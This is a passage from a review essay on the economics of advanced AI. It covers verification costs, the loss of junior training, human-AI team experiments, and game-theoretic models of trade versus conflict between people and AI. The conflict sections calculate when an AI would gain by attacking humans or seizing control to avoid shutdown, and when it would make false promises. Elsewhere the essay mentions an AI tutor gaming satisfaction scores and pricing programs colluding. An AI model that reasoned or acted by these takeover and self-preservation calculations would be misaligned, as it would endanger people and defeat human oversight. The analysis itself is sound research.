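Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reply to Restrepo that people will be missed, because somebody has to verify what AI produces. Their formula for effective labour is

*L* = *V*^(1 − *a*) × *M*^*a*.

*M* is work whose success someone can measure, and in which people and AI are substitutes. AI labour counts towards *M* only if people can verify it. *V* is the human capacity to steer and verify AI where no reliable measure exists. It equals the time people spend on this multiplied by their experience. The formula is multiplicative, so effective labour falls to zero if *V* does. If *a* is ½, a hundredfold increase in verified AI work raises effective labour only tenfold.

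#### Two cost curves

For each task, Catalini and colleagues compare two costs:

- cost to automate = complexity of the task / (compute × knowledge)
- cost to verify = expert's wage × time until errors show / expert's experience

Firms can safely automate a task if using AI costs less than paying a person to do it, and if checking the AI's work costs less than they are willing to spend on checking. The cost of automating falls quickly as compute grows, but the cost of checking depends on human time and experience, which grow slowly if at all.

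Suppose an expert earns $100 an hour and has an experience score of 10. Verifying a software fix whose faults appear within an hour costs $10, while verifying an investment plan whose faults take 1,000 hours to appear costs $10,000. A firm willing to spend up to $500 on verification can afford to check the fix but not the plan. If AI can produce either for $5, the firm may be tempted to use it for both.

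Catalini and colleagues call the result "counterfeit utility", meaning output that passes every available test but fails to do what people wanted. One of their examples is an AI tutor that gets high satisfaction scores by giving pupils the answers. Such output uses up real resources and counts as production until the damage appears.

The verification formula probably overstates the cost of checking slow tasks, because an expert does not work for all of the 1,000 hours it might take for an error to show. Catalini and colleagues defend the formula by counting the time the expert is liable for a mistake, but a firm could often insure against that risk for less than the expert's full wage.

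#### The limit on how much people can check

Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a simpler formula for the same bottleneck. If machines can do a share *m* of the checking, the share of output that gets checked is

*m* + (1 − *m*) × (human checking capacity / human checking needed),

up to a maximum of 100%. Suppose machines can do 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest. Then 60% of the output gets checked. If AI doubles the amount of output, this falls to 40%. If machines can do all the checking, it stays at 100% however much AI produces, which is roughly the position with computer-checked proofs.

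Better AI tools can reduce the human share of the work. *The Checking Problem* (2026) measured how much of an AI tool's output a reviewer had to read to keep errors within a set limit. Reviewers had to read all of a plain tool's output, because nothing showed which answers were safe to skip. When the tool had to cite sources and state its confidence, they had to read only 49%.

### The missing junior loop

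Even the present capacity to verify AI may not last. Experts learn to recognise mistakes largely by doing routine work when they are young, and AI is well suited to taking over that work. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". In the simplest version of their model, the stock of experience *S* changes each year by

practice − *d* × *S*,

where *d* is the rate at which experience is lost. The stock eventually settles at practice divided by *d*. If people gain 0.5 units a year from routine work and lose 5% of their experience a year, it settles at 10. If AI takes over four-fifths of the routine work, it settles at 2, and verification costs five times as much. But it takes about 14 years to get halfway there, so firms could save money for a long time before the shortage became obvious.

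The market may not correct this. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models novices who accept low wages in exchange for training as they work beside experts. When AI does the novices' work, they have less to offer in exchange, and they cannot borrow against the higher earnings that training would bring.

Experts also speed up their own replacement, because each time they correct an AI, they produce data that its developer can use to train the next version. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse" and point out that an individual expert gains little by refusing, since somebody else will sell the same knowledge.

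Simulated practice could fill the gap, much as flight simulators do for pilots. In the example, people would need 0.4 units of it a year to keep their experience at 10. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge a limit to this, because AI can also learn any task that a simulator can reproduce perfectly.

The evidence that AI is already reducing junior employment is mixed. Gan cites payroll data showing that employment of workers aged 22–25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers after late 2022. Another study found that junior employment fell by about 9% at firms adopting generative AI, relative to other firms, mainly because the adopting firms hired fewer people. But a third study found that the effect of AI on hiring shrank sharply, and often disappeared, once the researchers accounted for remote work. Gan's own test found no effect on young workers' employment, though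 it could not measure hiring.

*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reports a survey experiment in which managers were less willing to use AI instead of a new junior employee when the tasks required judgement, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. If firms keep juniors for such tasks, some of the training may survive. Nobody has yet tested whether juniors who lose routine work become worse experts. Gan's model implies that the number of senior experts cannot fall until the juniors who were not hired would have become senior.

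### AI that checks AI

Catalini and colleagues expect that using AI to check AI, the obvious response to a shortage of human checkers, will become very cheap but create false confidence. If the AI doing the work and the AI checking it learned from similar data, they will probably make the same mistakes. A larger share of output would then appear verified while its real quality fell.

Error correlation is a problem here too. Steyvers and colleagues' image-recognition networks shared more errors with each other than with people. In *The Checking Problem*, reviewers had to read 44% of the output when a tool checked its own work, slightly less than when the output came with citations and confidence scores. But self-checking was the only arrangement that exceeded the error limit, and it took 2.3 times as long to run.

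However, a tool that checks itself is an extreme case, and a separate AI with different training might do better. Catalini and colleagues assume a large penalty for correlated errors but do not estimate its size. That size matters because a cheap AI checker that misses many errors could still be better than an expert who has time to read only one report in a hundred.

### The assumption that divides the two models

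In Restrepo's model, *α* is finite for every kind of bottleneck work, including verification. In Catalini and colleagues' model, AI cannot supply the human part of verification at any price, so *α* is effectively infinite for that work. This difference is enough to reverse the result for labour's share.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) shows this by changing only that assumption. It supposes that some essential physical work cannot be automated, and that output is the product of physical and cognitive work, each raised to an exponent. Labour's share of income then tends to the exponent on physical work instead of to zero. If the two exponents are equal, labour receives half of all income however much compute there is. The calculation would be the same if the task that cannot be automated were checking AI's work.

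Labour's share of income can fall to zero even when some work takes far more compute to automate than the rest. In one of Bara's examples, replacing physical work takes ten million times as much compute as replacing cognitive work. With compute growing by about 22% a year, AI takes over the physical work after about 92 years, and labour's share falls to zero. People keep a lasting share only if AI can never do some bottleneck work, or if compute stops growing.

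Catalini and colleagues do not show that verification is such a task. They define the human part of verification as whatever nobody can yet measure, so a check stops counting as human once a machine can do it. Some human verification therefore remains only if some important work can never be measured. They describe the human part as shrinking, and expect AI to take over many of the judgements that people now make.

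The law could require human involvement even where AI can check everything. Gan assumes that some evaluation will always stay human because people cannot fully delegate certification and liability. Such a rule would protect wages, but it would not by itself make human checking useful. If the law required a clinician to approve every electrocardiogram, hospitals would need clinicians however accurate the AI became. But if those clinicians overruled the AI as often and as wrongly as the ones in Campagner and colleagues' study, patients would get worse readings than from the AI alone.

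## Game theory of cooperation when interests and power differ

Economic models of people working alongside AI assume that the stronger party pays for what it wants. An AI with its own aims might be able to take what it wants instead. Game theory can compare what such an AI would gain from continued trade with what it could expect to gain from a single fight.

### A game of trade or conflict

Suppose an AI and a group of people trade once in every round, and each trade is worth *g* to the AI. Each round counts *δ* times as much as the one before, where the discount factor *δ* is less than 1 because the AI may prefer earlier gains and the trade might end. Trading indefinitely is then worth *g*/(1 − *δ*) to the AI.

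The AI can also attack. It wins with probability *p* and takes a prize *V*, which is the value to the AI of everything the people own. If it loses, it gets nothing. Fighting costs *C* either way, and no trade follows. The AI does at least as well by trading if

*g*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *pV* − *C*.

Let each trade be worth 3, the discount factor 0.99, the prize 500 and the cost of fighting 50. Trade is worth 300. If the AI has a 50% chance of winning, an attack is worth 200, so the AI keeps trading. At 90%, an attack is worth 400, and trade is no longer an equilibrium. The turning point depends on how much the AI gains from trade:

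| AI's gain per round | Value of continued trade | Attack pays if the chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | Never pays |
| 3 | 300 | 70% |
| 1 | 100 | 30% |
| 0 | 0 | 10% |

In the top row, continued trade is worth exactly as much to the AI as everything the people own, so the cost of fighting makes an attack a loss even if the AI is sure to win. In the bottom row, trade with the people is worth nothing to the AI, so only the cost and risk of a fight deter it from attacking. Peace also requires the people to prefer trade to attacking the AI, for example by shutting it down. They make the same comparison using their own figures.

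A more capable AI would probably be more likely to win a fight and lose less in it. It might also gain more from trade, since human help would free it for more valuable work, but it could make better use of captured land and power stations as well. If trade and what it could capture both become ten times as valuable to the AI, while it would still lose 50 by fighting, the chance of winning above which attacking is better for it than trading falls from 70% to 61%.

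The value of trade also depends on how likely people are to switch the AI off. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns a fixed reward at each step. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per step, continuing under human control is worth about 50 times that reward. Taking control is worth 99 times the reward, minus any losses from the takeover. The AI therefore gains by taking control if those losses are less than about 49 times the reward. Saklakov proves that no stable peace exists if the AI loses nothing by fighting, because people who foresee an attack will try to shut the AI down first.

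Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt were worth nothing to the AI, it would need at least a 51% chance of success to justify trying, even if fighting caused it no losses. The formula also implies that cutting the risk of shutdown to 0.1% per step would raise the value of carrying on to 91. A takeover that was sure to succeed would then be worthwhile only if the AI's losses from it were below 8. People could therefore make a takeover less attractive by using the off switch less often, but they would be slower to stop an AI that was preparing one.

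### Ants and horses

People who doubt that a very powerful AI would trade with humans often point out that humans do not trade with ants. Grace (2023) replies that we would if we could talk to them. Ants could clean the insides of pipes or carry glue into small cracks. A colony of a million eats about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost around $3 if it were sugar. Grace guesses that the colony would work for $5 a day and could clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria for less than a human cleaner would charge.

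People cannot take ants' services by force, since killing the ants would end the services. They cannot trade for them because they cannot tell ants what they want or promise anything in return, and an ant may not remember an agreement for five minutes. AI can talk to people, so this obstacle does not apply. The two sides would not need to share many ideas to trade. Both people and ants would gain if ants could understand a single offer, such as honey in the garden in return for leaving the kitchen.

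Grace concedes that humans may eventually be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to humans, because ants can do things that humans cannot, while AI may come to do everything that humans can.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that the theory of comparative advantage assumes either party can refuse to trade and be left alone, because it compares trade with each party producing alone. Horses could not refuse to work for their owners, who kept them while they were useful. When cars replaced them, many became worth more slaughtered for glue than kept for work.

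In Ricardo's example, England and Portugal trade cloth and wine. An English dictator who had conquered Portugal would still want to divide the work efficiently, but he would decide whether the Portuguese benefited. Similarly, Europeans could gain from trading with Native Americans, but could perhaps gain more by taking their land.

These arguments concern different sides of the inequality. Grace gives good reasons to think that *g* can be positive even when the gap in power is huge. The horse argument shows that a positive *g* is not enough, because the AI compares trade with *pV* − *C*, not zero. People are safest when most of their value to the AI lies in things that a fight would destroy, such as their skills and goodwill, and most in danger when they have little to sell but occupy valuable land.

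### Rights that would change the payoffs

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose using the law to make trade more attractive to both sides. They consider an AI of roughly human ability whose goals partly conflict with its owner's. The law treats the AI as property, so the owner may delete or retrain it, and the state will help if it resists. The AI therefore has a reason to strike first. People who realise this have a reason to strike even earlier. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the problem with these payoffs:

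| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and the AI face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual peace to mutual attack. Threatening to punish the AI has little effect because it already expects people to shut it down.

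A right not to be deleted could give an AI reason to submit to human control rather than fight, but only under some payoffs. Suppose the right raises the payoff of an AI that submits from 0 to 1,500 and lowers the humans' payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI then prefers submission to mutual attack, and the humans still prefer controlling it to leaving it alone. If a one-sided attack had been worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such transfer could work, because the AI would need more than 1,000 and the humans more than 3,000. The AI would also have reason to doubt the humans' promise, because they lose more the better they keep it.

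Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. An AI might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Without a court, each side would be tempted to take the other's goods and give nothing in return. If a court makes cheats pay compensation, both sides gain by keeping the bargain. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

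They leave out discounting, which they say would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But if the discount factor *δ* is too low, no number of trades is enough. Endless trade is worth at most 3/(1 − *δ*), which reaches 5,000 only if *δ* is at least 0.9994. At 0.999, it is worth at most 3,000. The condition is easy to meet if the parties trade every hour but very demanding if they trade once a year.

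Even when trade is worth more than an attack, each side has to trust the other. The game has become what theorists call a stag hunt, in which mutual trade and mutual attack are both equilibria. If trade is worth *X* in total and one side thinks the other will trade with probability *b*, trading is the better choice when

*bX* > 5,000*b* + 1,000(1 − *b*).

With *X* at 5,001, each side must be 99.9% sure that the other will not attack in order to choose peace. With *X* at 6,000, it must be more than 50% sure, and with *X* at 14,000, more than 10%. Trade therefore does little for peace until it is worth well over 5,000. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AIs rights would also increase trust by signalling to them that people intend to trade.

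*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) also models the relationship as a stag hunt, but argues that current AI development does not meet the conditions for trust. Even developers cannot see an AI's goals. AIs have no reason to believe that people are looking after their welfare and no way to deal with people who break an agreement.

There is some evidence that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less interfaith conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings may not apply to AI, because the people studied all needed food and land, and none could copy themselves or do without the other group's labour.

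Salib and Goldstein accept that rights will not prevent conflict if human labour loses its value to AI, or if AI is so powerful that it would lose almost nothing by fighting. They also think that an AI short of energy might let people starve, because people use energy too, while an AI short of chips could gain by hiring them. They expect cooperation to last until AI is very powerful, but that depends on future trade being very valuable. In the game with a gain of 3 per round, the AI attacks once its chance of winning passes 70%.

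### Who would enforce the agreement

Courts cannot enforce an AI's promise not to overthrow them. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this, so the contracts they propose cover only ordinary goods and services. Their proposal relies on the prospect of future trade to prevent an attack, and a court cannot restore that deterrent once the AI no longer values future trade.

*Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that AIs could help with enforcement. It proposes giving AIs inalienable ownership of their own weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and of the computing power they need to exist. If one AI tried to seize control, people and the other AIs would share an interest in stopping it, but only if those other AIs would lose from the takeover. Salib and Goldstein note that millions of copies with identical goals may act as a single party, so they would be bad at policing one another.

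*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) responds to the worry that rights for AIs would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous one. It argues that human rights often conflict and that legal systems resolve these conflicts by weighing the rights against each other. An AI could therefore have a right to due process and still be shut down if it became dangerous. Due process might help in Saklakov's model, where a lower risk of shutdown makes peace more attractive, but it would not help in an emergency if the AI could complete its attack before the hearing ended.

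### Whether commitments survive a shift in power

A change in power need not cause a war, because the weaker side can accept worse terms. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each side more than 40%. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 90%, it can expect 72% from fighting and people can expect 8%. Peace is still possible, but people might keep little more than 8%. That would hardly count as cooperation, since people would have been better off if the AI had left them alone.

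A rapid shift in power is more dangerous. Suppose the world's resources yield 100 a year for ten years, and war would permanently destroy a fifth of them and leave the rest to the winner. People have a 50% chance of winning a war against the AI now, but only 5% from next year. Fighting now would give them 40 a year on average, or 400 in total. If they wait, they can expect only 4 a year from a later war, so the AI need not offer them much more than that. The most it would give them each year without preferring war is 24. Even if it gave them everything in the first year and 24 a year afterwards, they would get only 316, less than they could expect from fighting now.

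The AI would like to promise people a larger share later, and both sides could gain if people believed it. But once the AI is stronger, it will have no reason to keep the promise. Political scientists call this the "Thucydides Trap", after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power.

Salib and Goldstein argue that contract rights avoid the trap because trade makes both sides richer. That seems too optimistic, because in the example peace already produces more than war and people still do better by fighting now. They would need to be sure of at least 33 a year after the shift, which a larger total does not guarantee by itself. Salib and Goldstein also propose a more direct safeguard of denying AIs the right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. These limits could make the change in power slower and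 easier to predict, as long as people were still strong enough to impose them.

### Which cooperative capacities greater capability supplies

Dafoe and colleagues divide the skills of cooperation into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Governments need all four to prepare for a pandemic. They have to understand one another well enough to agree on a fair division of the cost, and report outbreaks honestly. They must also keep their promises to share supplies when their own citizens are short of them, and build international bodies to coordinate the work.

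Greater capability most clearly improves an AI's understanding. An AI that knows what people want can find bargains they would not have thought of. It may also know the worst terms they would accept, and offer them nothing better. People may understand the AI less well as it becomes more complex, which makes it harder to tell whether it is preparing to attack.

Better communication helps partners who share a goal. If their goals differ, a capable AI may be able to make a false promise as convincing as a true one, so its partner learns less from what it says.

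Greater capability probably weakens the capacity for commitment more than any other. Dafoe and colleagues list reputation, contracts and hardware among the devices that can make a promise believable. Reputation and contracts work by penalizing those who break their word, but a party that no longer needs its partners or fears the courts can ignore the penalty. Hardware might work better if it could physically prevent an AI from breaking an agreement, but people would have to be sure that a much more capable AI could not get around it.

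AI could strengthen institutions by monitoring agreements and mediating disputes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) mentions both uses but warns that people may also adopt AI to gain an advantage over rivals, which could make conflicts start faster and grow larger. An AI that settled human disputes might still have new disputes with other AIs.

Artificial agents can help people cooperate without being very capable. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a few bots that behaved randomly improved coordination among people in a network. In another, bots that always cooperated helped sustain cooperation among people. Han and colleagues caution that models of groups containing both people and artificial agents usually treat the agents as independent, whereas in practice one company might control many of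 them.

### Cooperation as a choice between equilibria

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that the usual way of building AI prepares it poorly for such situations. They use "solipsistic" to mean that developers train and test an AI as though the rest of the world would stay the same after its release. In reality, people, organisations and other AIs change their behaviour in response.

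A group can often settle into any of several stable patterns of behaviour, some much better for its members than others. Trivedi and colleagues define cooperation as the process by which a society reaches the good patterns and avoids the bad ones. This definition is broader than the usual one because it can include competition between individuals if that leads to a good result. It also means that testing an AI alone can't show whether it is cooperative.

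In one example, competing AI systems book restaurant tables in a city. Each makes extra bookings to improve its own users' chances, and restaurants respond by overbooking. Although every system has done what its designers asked, fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables while hundreds of people cannot get a meal.

Invented numbers show how training can miss the problem. Suppose more aggressive booking raises a user's chance of getting a table by four percentage points if restaurants do nothing, but their response lowers it by six. The user ends up two points worse off. A test on last year's bookings shows only the gain, so the developer makes the system more aggressive still. Trivedi and colleagues call this pattern "self-undermining". They express it as

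total effect on performance = direct effect + effect of others' responses.

An AI undermines itself when the direct effect is positive but the responses do more harm than the direct effect does good.

Trivedi and colleagues doubt that even a very capable AI could predict these responses and allow for them. Releasing the AI creates a new situation, and others may change their plans once they know what it predicts. Traders, for example, can make forecasts wrong by acting on them, and decades of better models have not made markets reliably predictable over long periods. Even an AI that predicted everything correctly would, in their view, lack legitimacy if it imposed the result without letting people object.

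They also reject the idea that competition will eliminate uncooperative AI. For that to happen, parties need to meet repeatedly, recognise one another and punish bad behaviour. But a developer can retrain an AI or hide who is responsible for it. Competition can also lead AIs to cooperate at people's expense, as when pricing programs learn to keep prices high without being told to collude.

#### What the argument does not prove

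The formal result shows that self-undermining can happen, but not that it is likely. Trivedi and colleagues assume that others' responses harm the AI's performance and that this harm outweighs the direct gain, and the conclusion follows almost immediately from these assumptions. Others' responses can also improve the AI's performance. For example, if a self-driving car always gives way in the same manner, other drivers may learn to rely on this, and the car will do better on the road than it did in tests.

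An AI could still do well despite the limits on prediction, either by being right often enough or by continuing to learn after its release as others adapt. Trivedi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which language models retaliated unforgivingly in repeated games and failed to coordinate, but newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

The argument also depends on other parties being able to respond. Restaurants can change their booking rules, and customers can stop using an app. If an AI became so powerful that nobody could respond effectively, the second term in the formula would shrink towards zero. The AI would no longer undermine itself by ignoring everyone else, so it would lose one of its reasons to cooperate.

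## Controlled experiments on human-AI teams

Most experiments on human-AI teams measure how well the team completes a task. They are therefore good tests of theories about joint judgement and reliance, but poorly suited to testing theories about bargaining or conflict. To show complementarity, an experiment must measure how the person performs alone, how the AI performs alone, and how the two perform together. Many experiments don't measure the AI's performance alone.

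### The 2024 meta-analysis

The usual reference point is the meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, published between January 2020 and June 2023. These described 106 experiments that reported the performance of humans alone, AI alone, and the two together.

To compare such different tasks, they converted each result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

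The average hides a lot of variation. Among 315 comparisons that measured accuracy in decisions, the team beat both parties in 140. Two conditions made a clear difference:

| Condition | Comparisons | Team against the better party |
|---|---|---|
| Human stronger alone | 121 | +0.46 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 |
| Creating something, such as a text | 34 | +0.19 |
| Deciding between options or giving a number | 336 | −0.27 |

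The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, since there were so few of them, but the difference between creative tasks and decision tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often combines a part that needs human insight with routine filling in of details, which an AI does well.

In more than 95% of the systems, the person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. The result therefore depended on how well people knew when to trust the AI, and Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are better at judging this. One experiment used the same design for several tasks, including detecting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds, and the AI was right 73% of the time on both. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and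 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone.

In two experiments where the designers divided the work in advance, people and AI together outperformed the AI alone, even though the AI was better than the people. In one, the AI classified an image itself when it was more confident than it expected a person to be, and otherwise passed the image to a person. People scored 67% alone, the AI 75%, and the combination 84%. In the other, physical therapists corrected the features an AI used to assess a patient, and the AI then made the assessment. The therapists scored 75% alone, the AI 87%, and the combination 93%. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work like this, and in the third, people wrote better summaries alone than by editing the AI's.

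Most of the AI systems were unlike today's. Deep learning models account for 198 of the 370 comparisons and simpler statistical models for 107. The other 65 used "Wizard of Oz" set-ups, in which a human or a script stands in for the AI. Teams using the simpler models did worst, with an average effect of −0.59, while teams using deep learning did about as well as the better of the human or AI alone (−0.02). The average also rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to +0.11 for those from 2023. Recchia and colleagues point out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 show no overall effect. Teams may have been improving, or researchers may have moved on to different tasks.

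### Newer studies with generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI. AI agents search for new papers, decide which ones qualify and extract the numbers, so the analysis can keep growing. By October 26, 2026 it covered 420 peer-reviewed papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. This shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments.

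Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone, so the other 88% can show only augmentation, meaning that people did better with AI than without it. They can't show whether the team outperformed the AI. Smaller experiments tended to report larger benefits for people, which can be a sign that disappointing results went unpublished.

Teams again did better when they divided the work. Unlike in 2024, people also gained more when the AI explained its answers. Both findings are exploratory, because the experiments that used these methods also differed from the rest in other ways. The automated process seems fairly reliable. An AI from a different developer agreed with 90% of the screening decisions in a sample and 83% of the later decisions about whether to include a paper, and found no wrong numbers in 30 papers. But because papers had to be peer-reviewed, the models in the data are usually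 older than the ones people are using.

The kidney trial by Bentegeac and colleagues, described at the start, is one of the few randomised trials to compare people alone, a recent model alone, and the two together. Access to GPT-5's suggestions closed about half of the 40-point gap between the physicians and GPT-5. The results were similar in the 2024 meta-analysis when the AI was stronger than the people. Advice raised people's scores by 0.74 and left them 0.54 below the AI, so it closed a little over half of the gap.

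People may also add little even when a computer combines their predictions with a model's. For *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, triage nurses at six emergency departments in the Mount Sinai system recorded whether they expected each patient to be admitted. Across 46,912 visits, the nurses were right 81.6% of the time and a machine learning model 85.4%, and adding the nurses' predictions to the model's brought no improvement, according to epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025). The researchers suspected that a yes-or-no answer had lost much of what the nurses knew, according to Digital Health Insights. A nurse who was 51% sure and one who was 99% sure would both have answered "yes". The study was observational, and unlike partners, the nurses and the model did not receive each other's predictions.

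In programming, even augmentation can fail. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) cites a trial by the evaluation group METR in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to what today's coding agents can do, but it is better evidence that people can misjudge whether an AI is helping them.

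### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports complementarity with an AI that was better at fact-checking than its human partners. In this Google DeepMind study, people and an AI checked 1,918 sentences from answers Google's chatbot Gemini had given to users. Three trained fact-checkers had already rated each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the truth.

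The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained for the task. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict, repeating the whole process 50 times. After discarding badly formatted attempts, the team took the most common verdict as the AI's answer and the share of attempts that agreed with it as the AI's confidence.

The human raters were 475 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants. The team had screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and individual raters on 75.1%. Taking the majority verdict of several raters raised the human score to 80.6%. (An appendix gives 84.7%, which is still below the AI.)

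Jain and colleagues then accepted the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62%, and used the raters' majority verdict for the other 280 sentences (14.6% of the total). On those, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The combination scored 89.3% overall, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. This gain of 1.6 points agrees with the deferral identity, which multiplies the share of sentences people handled (14.6%) by their advantage on them (10.8 points).

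The same figures show that this method missed more than half of the AI's errors. The AI made about 236 errors, but only about 111 were among the 280 sentences that went to people, so even raters who never made a mistake would have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%. The other 125 or so errors were in sentences about which the AI was confident. Sending those sentences to people as well would have made the result worse, because the AI was right on about 92% of them, a higher share than the raters got right.

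The team also chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences it used to measure the gain, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new sentences.

#### Why verdicts caused over-reliance

The next question was whether the AI could help people with the very sentences it found difficult. Jain and colleagues compared unaided raters with nine groups who saw different parts of the AI's work. Each group had about 72 people. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences for three of the groups:

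| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.)

Raters who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong. The AI was wrong on two-fifths of these sentences, so the losses cancelled most of the gains. Showing raters only quotations helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

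A likely reason is that people shown quotations have to reach their own conclusion instead of accepting the AI's verdict. The quotations could also be sound even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Hollnagel and Woods made a similar distinction between machines that extend what an operator can perceive and machines that interpret the world for the operator. Deferral makes the problem worse because it sends people the cases where the AI's interpretation is least reliable.

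Showing the AI's confidence did not prevent overreliance. On sentences the AI got wrong, raters who saw its verdict with a confidence score still did worse than unaided raters, even though these scores were all low and the raters had read warnings that the AI could be mistaken. Lack of effort does not seem to explain the overreliance. When the team offered a bonus worth an hour's pay for at least 80% accuracy, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still relied on them too much.

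One group saw a simple form of debate, in which the AI argued for both verdicts. The group's accuracy was 64.9%, not significantly different from that of unaided raters. The debate didn't help raters when the AI's own verdict was right or harm them when it was wrong. They may have ignored it because it was twice as long as any other form of help. The team had not trained the AI to argue both sides, so this was a weak test of debate.

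The evidence that showing only quotations helps is promising but not strong. The improvement has a *p*-value of 0.023, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 2% of the time. If none of the nine kinds of help tested worked, and the tests were independent, at least one such result would still appear by chance nearly one time in five.

#### Why the help stopped working

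The team repeated the quotations experiment with a larger group to get enough ratings for a majority vote. The majority was now right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and the combination with the AI reached 91.3% overall. But many of these raters could have taken part in earlier rounds, so some of the rise from 89.3% may have come from practice instead of the quotations.

A later round makes that more plausible. Individual raters without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Combining their majority verdicts with the AI's was right on 90.3%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference. On the 280 difficult sentences, people who saw the AI's full output with its confidence scored 70.0%, compared with 74.1% for those who saw none of it.

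The AI had not changed. Practised raters had probably become better at finding good sources themselves, so they gained less from the AI's searches. Its verdicts were wrong as often as before, and people who are right more often have more correct answers to lose by following a wrong verdict. (The people who kept returning may also have been the better raters from the start.)

This also makes learning to defer harder, because the track record it relies on can go out of date when the people improve, even if the AI stays the same.

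### Nurses given good and bad predictions

An average score can hide what happens when an AI fails badly. Morey, Rayo and Woods therefore use a method they call joint activity testing, in which people work through cases chosen to range from ones the AI handles very well to ones it gets badly wrong. The method comes from the same tradition as joint cognitive systems.

Their largest test involved 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten real cases from intensive care, with the patient's vital signs and laboratory results on screen. As Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes, they rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. High concern for patients who went on to have an emergency counted as good performance, as did low concern for those who did not. The participants worked under four conditions:

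- no help from the AI
- a percentage showing how likely the AI thought an emergency was
- notes from the AI marking the relevant data
- both the percentage and the notes

Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Morey and colleagues report that adding the notes to the percentage made no significant difference, even when the notes did not support the prediction. Notes alone had a similar but weaker effect, so showing evidence without a conclusion does not always protect people as well as it seemed to in the fact-checking study. The percentage appeared as a solid red bar, and a less striking display might have had less influence.

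The nurses and the AI had complementary strengths, because unaided nurses easily handled some of the cases that the AI got wrong. The nurses lost that advantage when they saw the AI's predictions. They did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong, and the predictions seem to have changed how they read the patient's data. Morey and colleagues don't think the nurses were leaving the decision to the AI to save effort.

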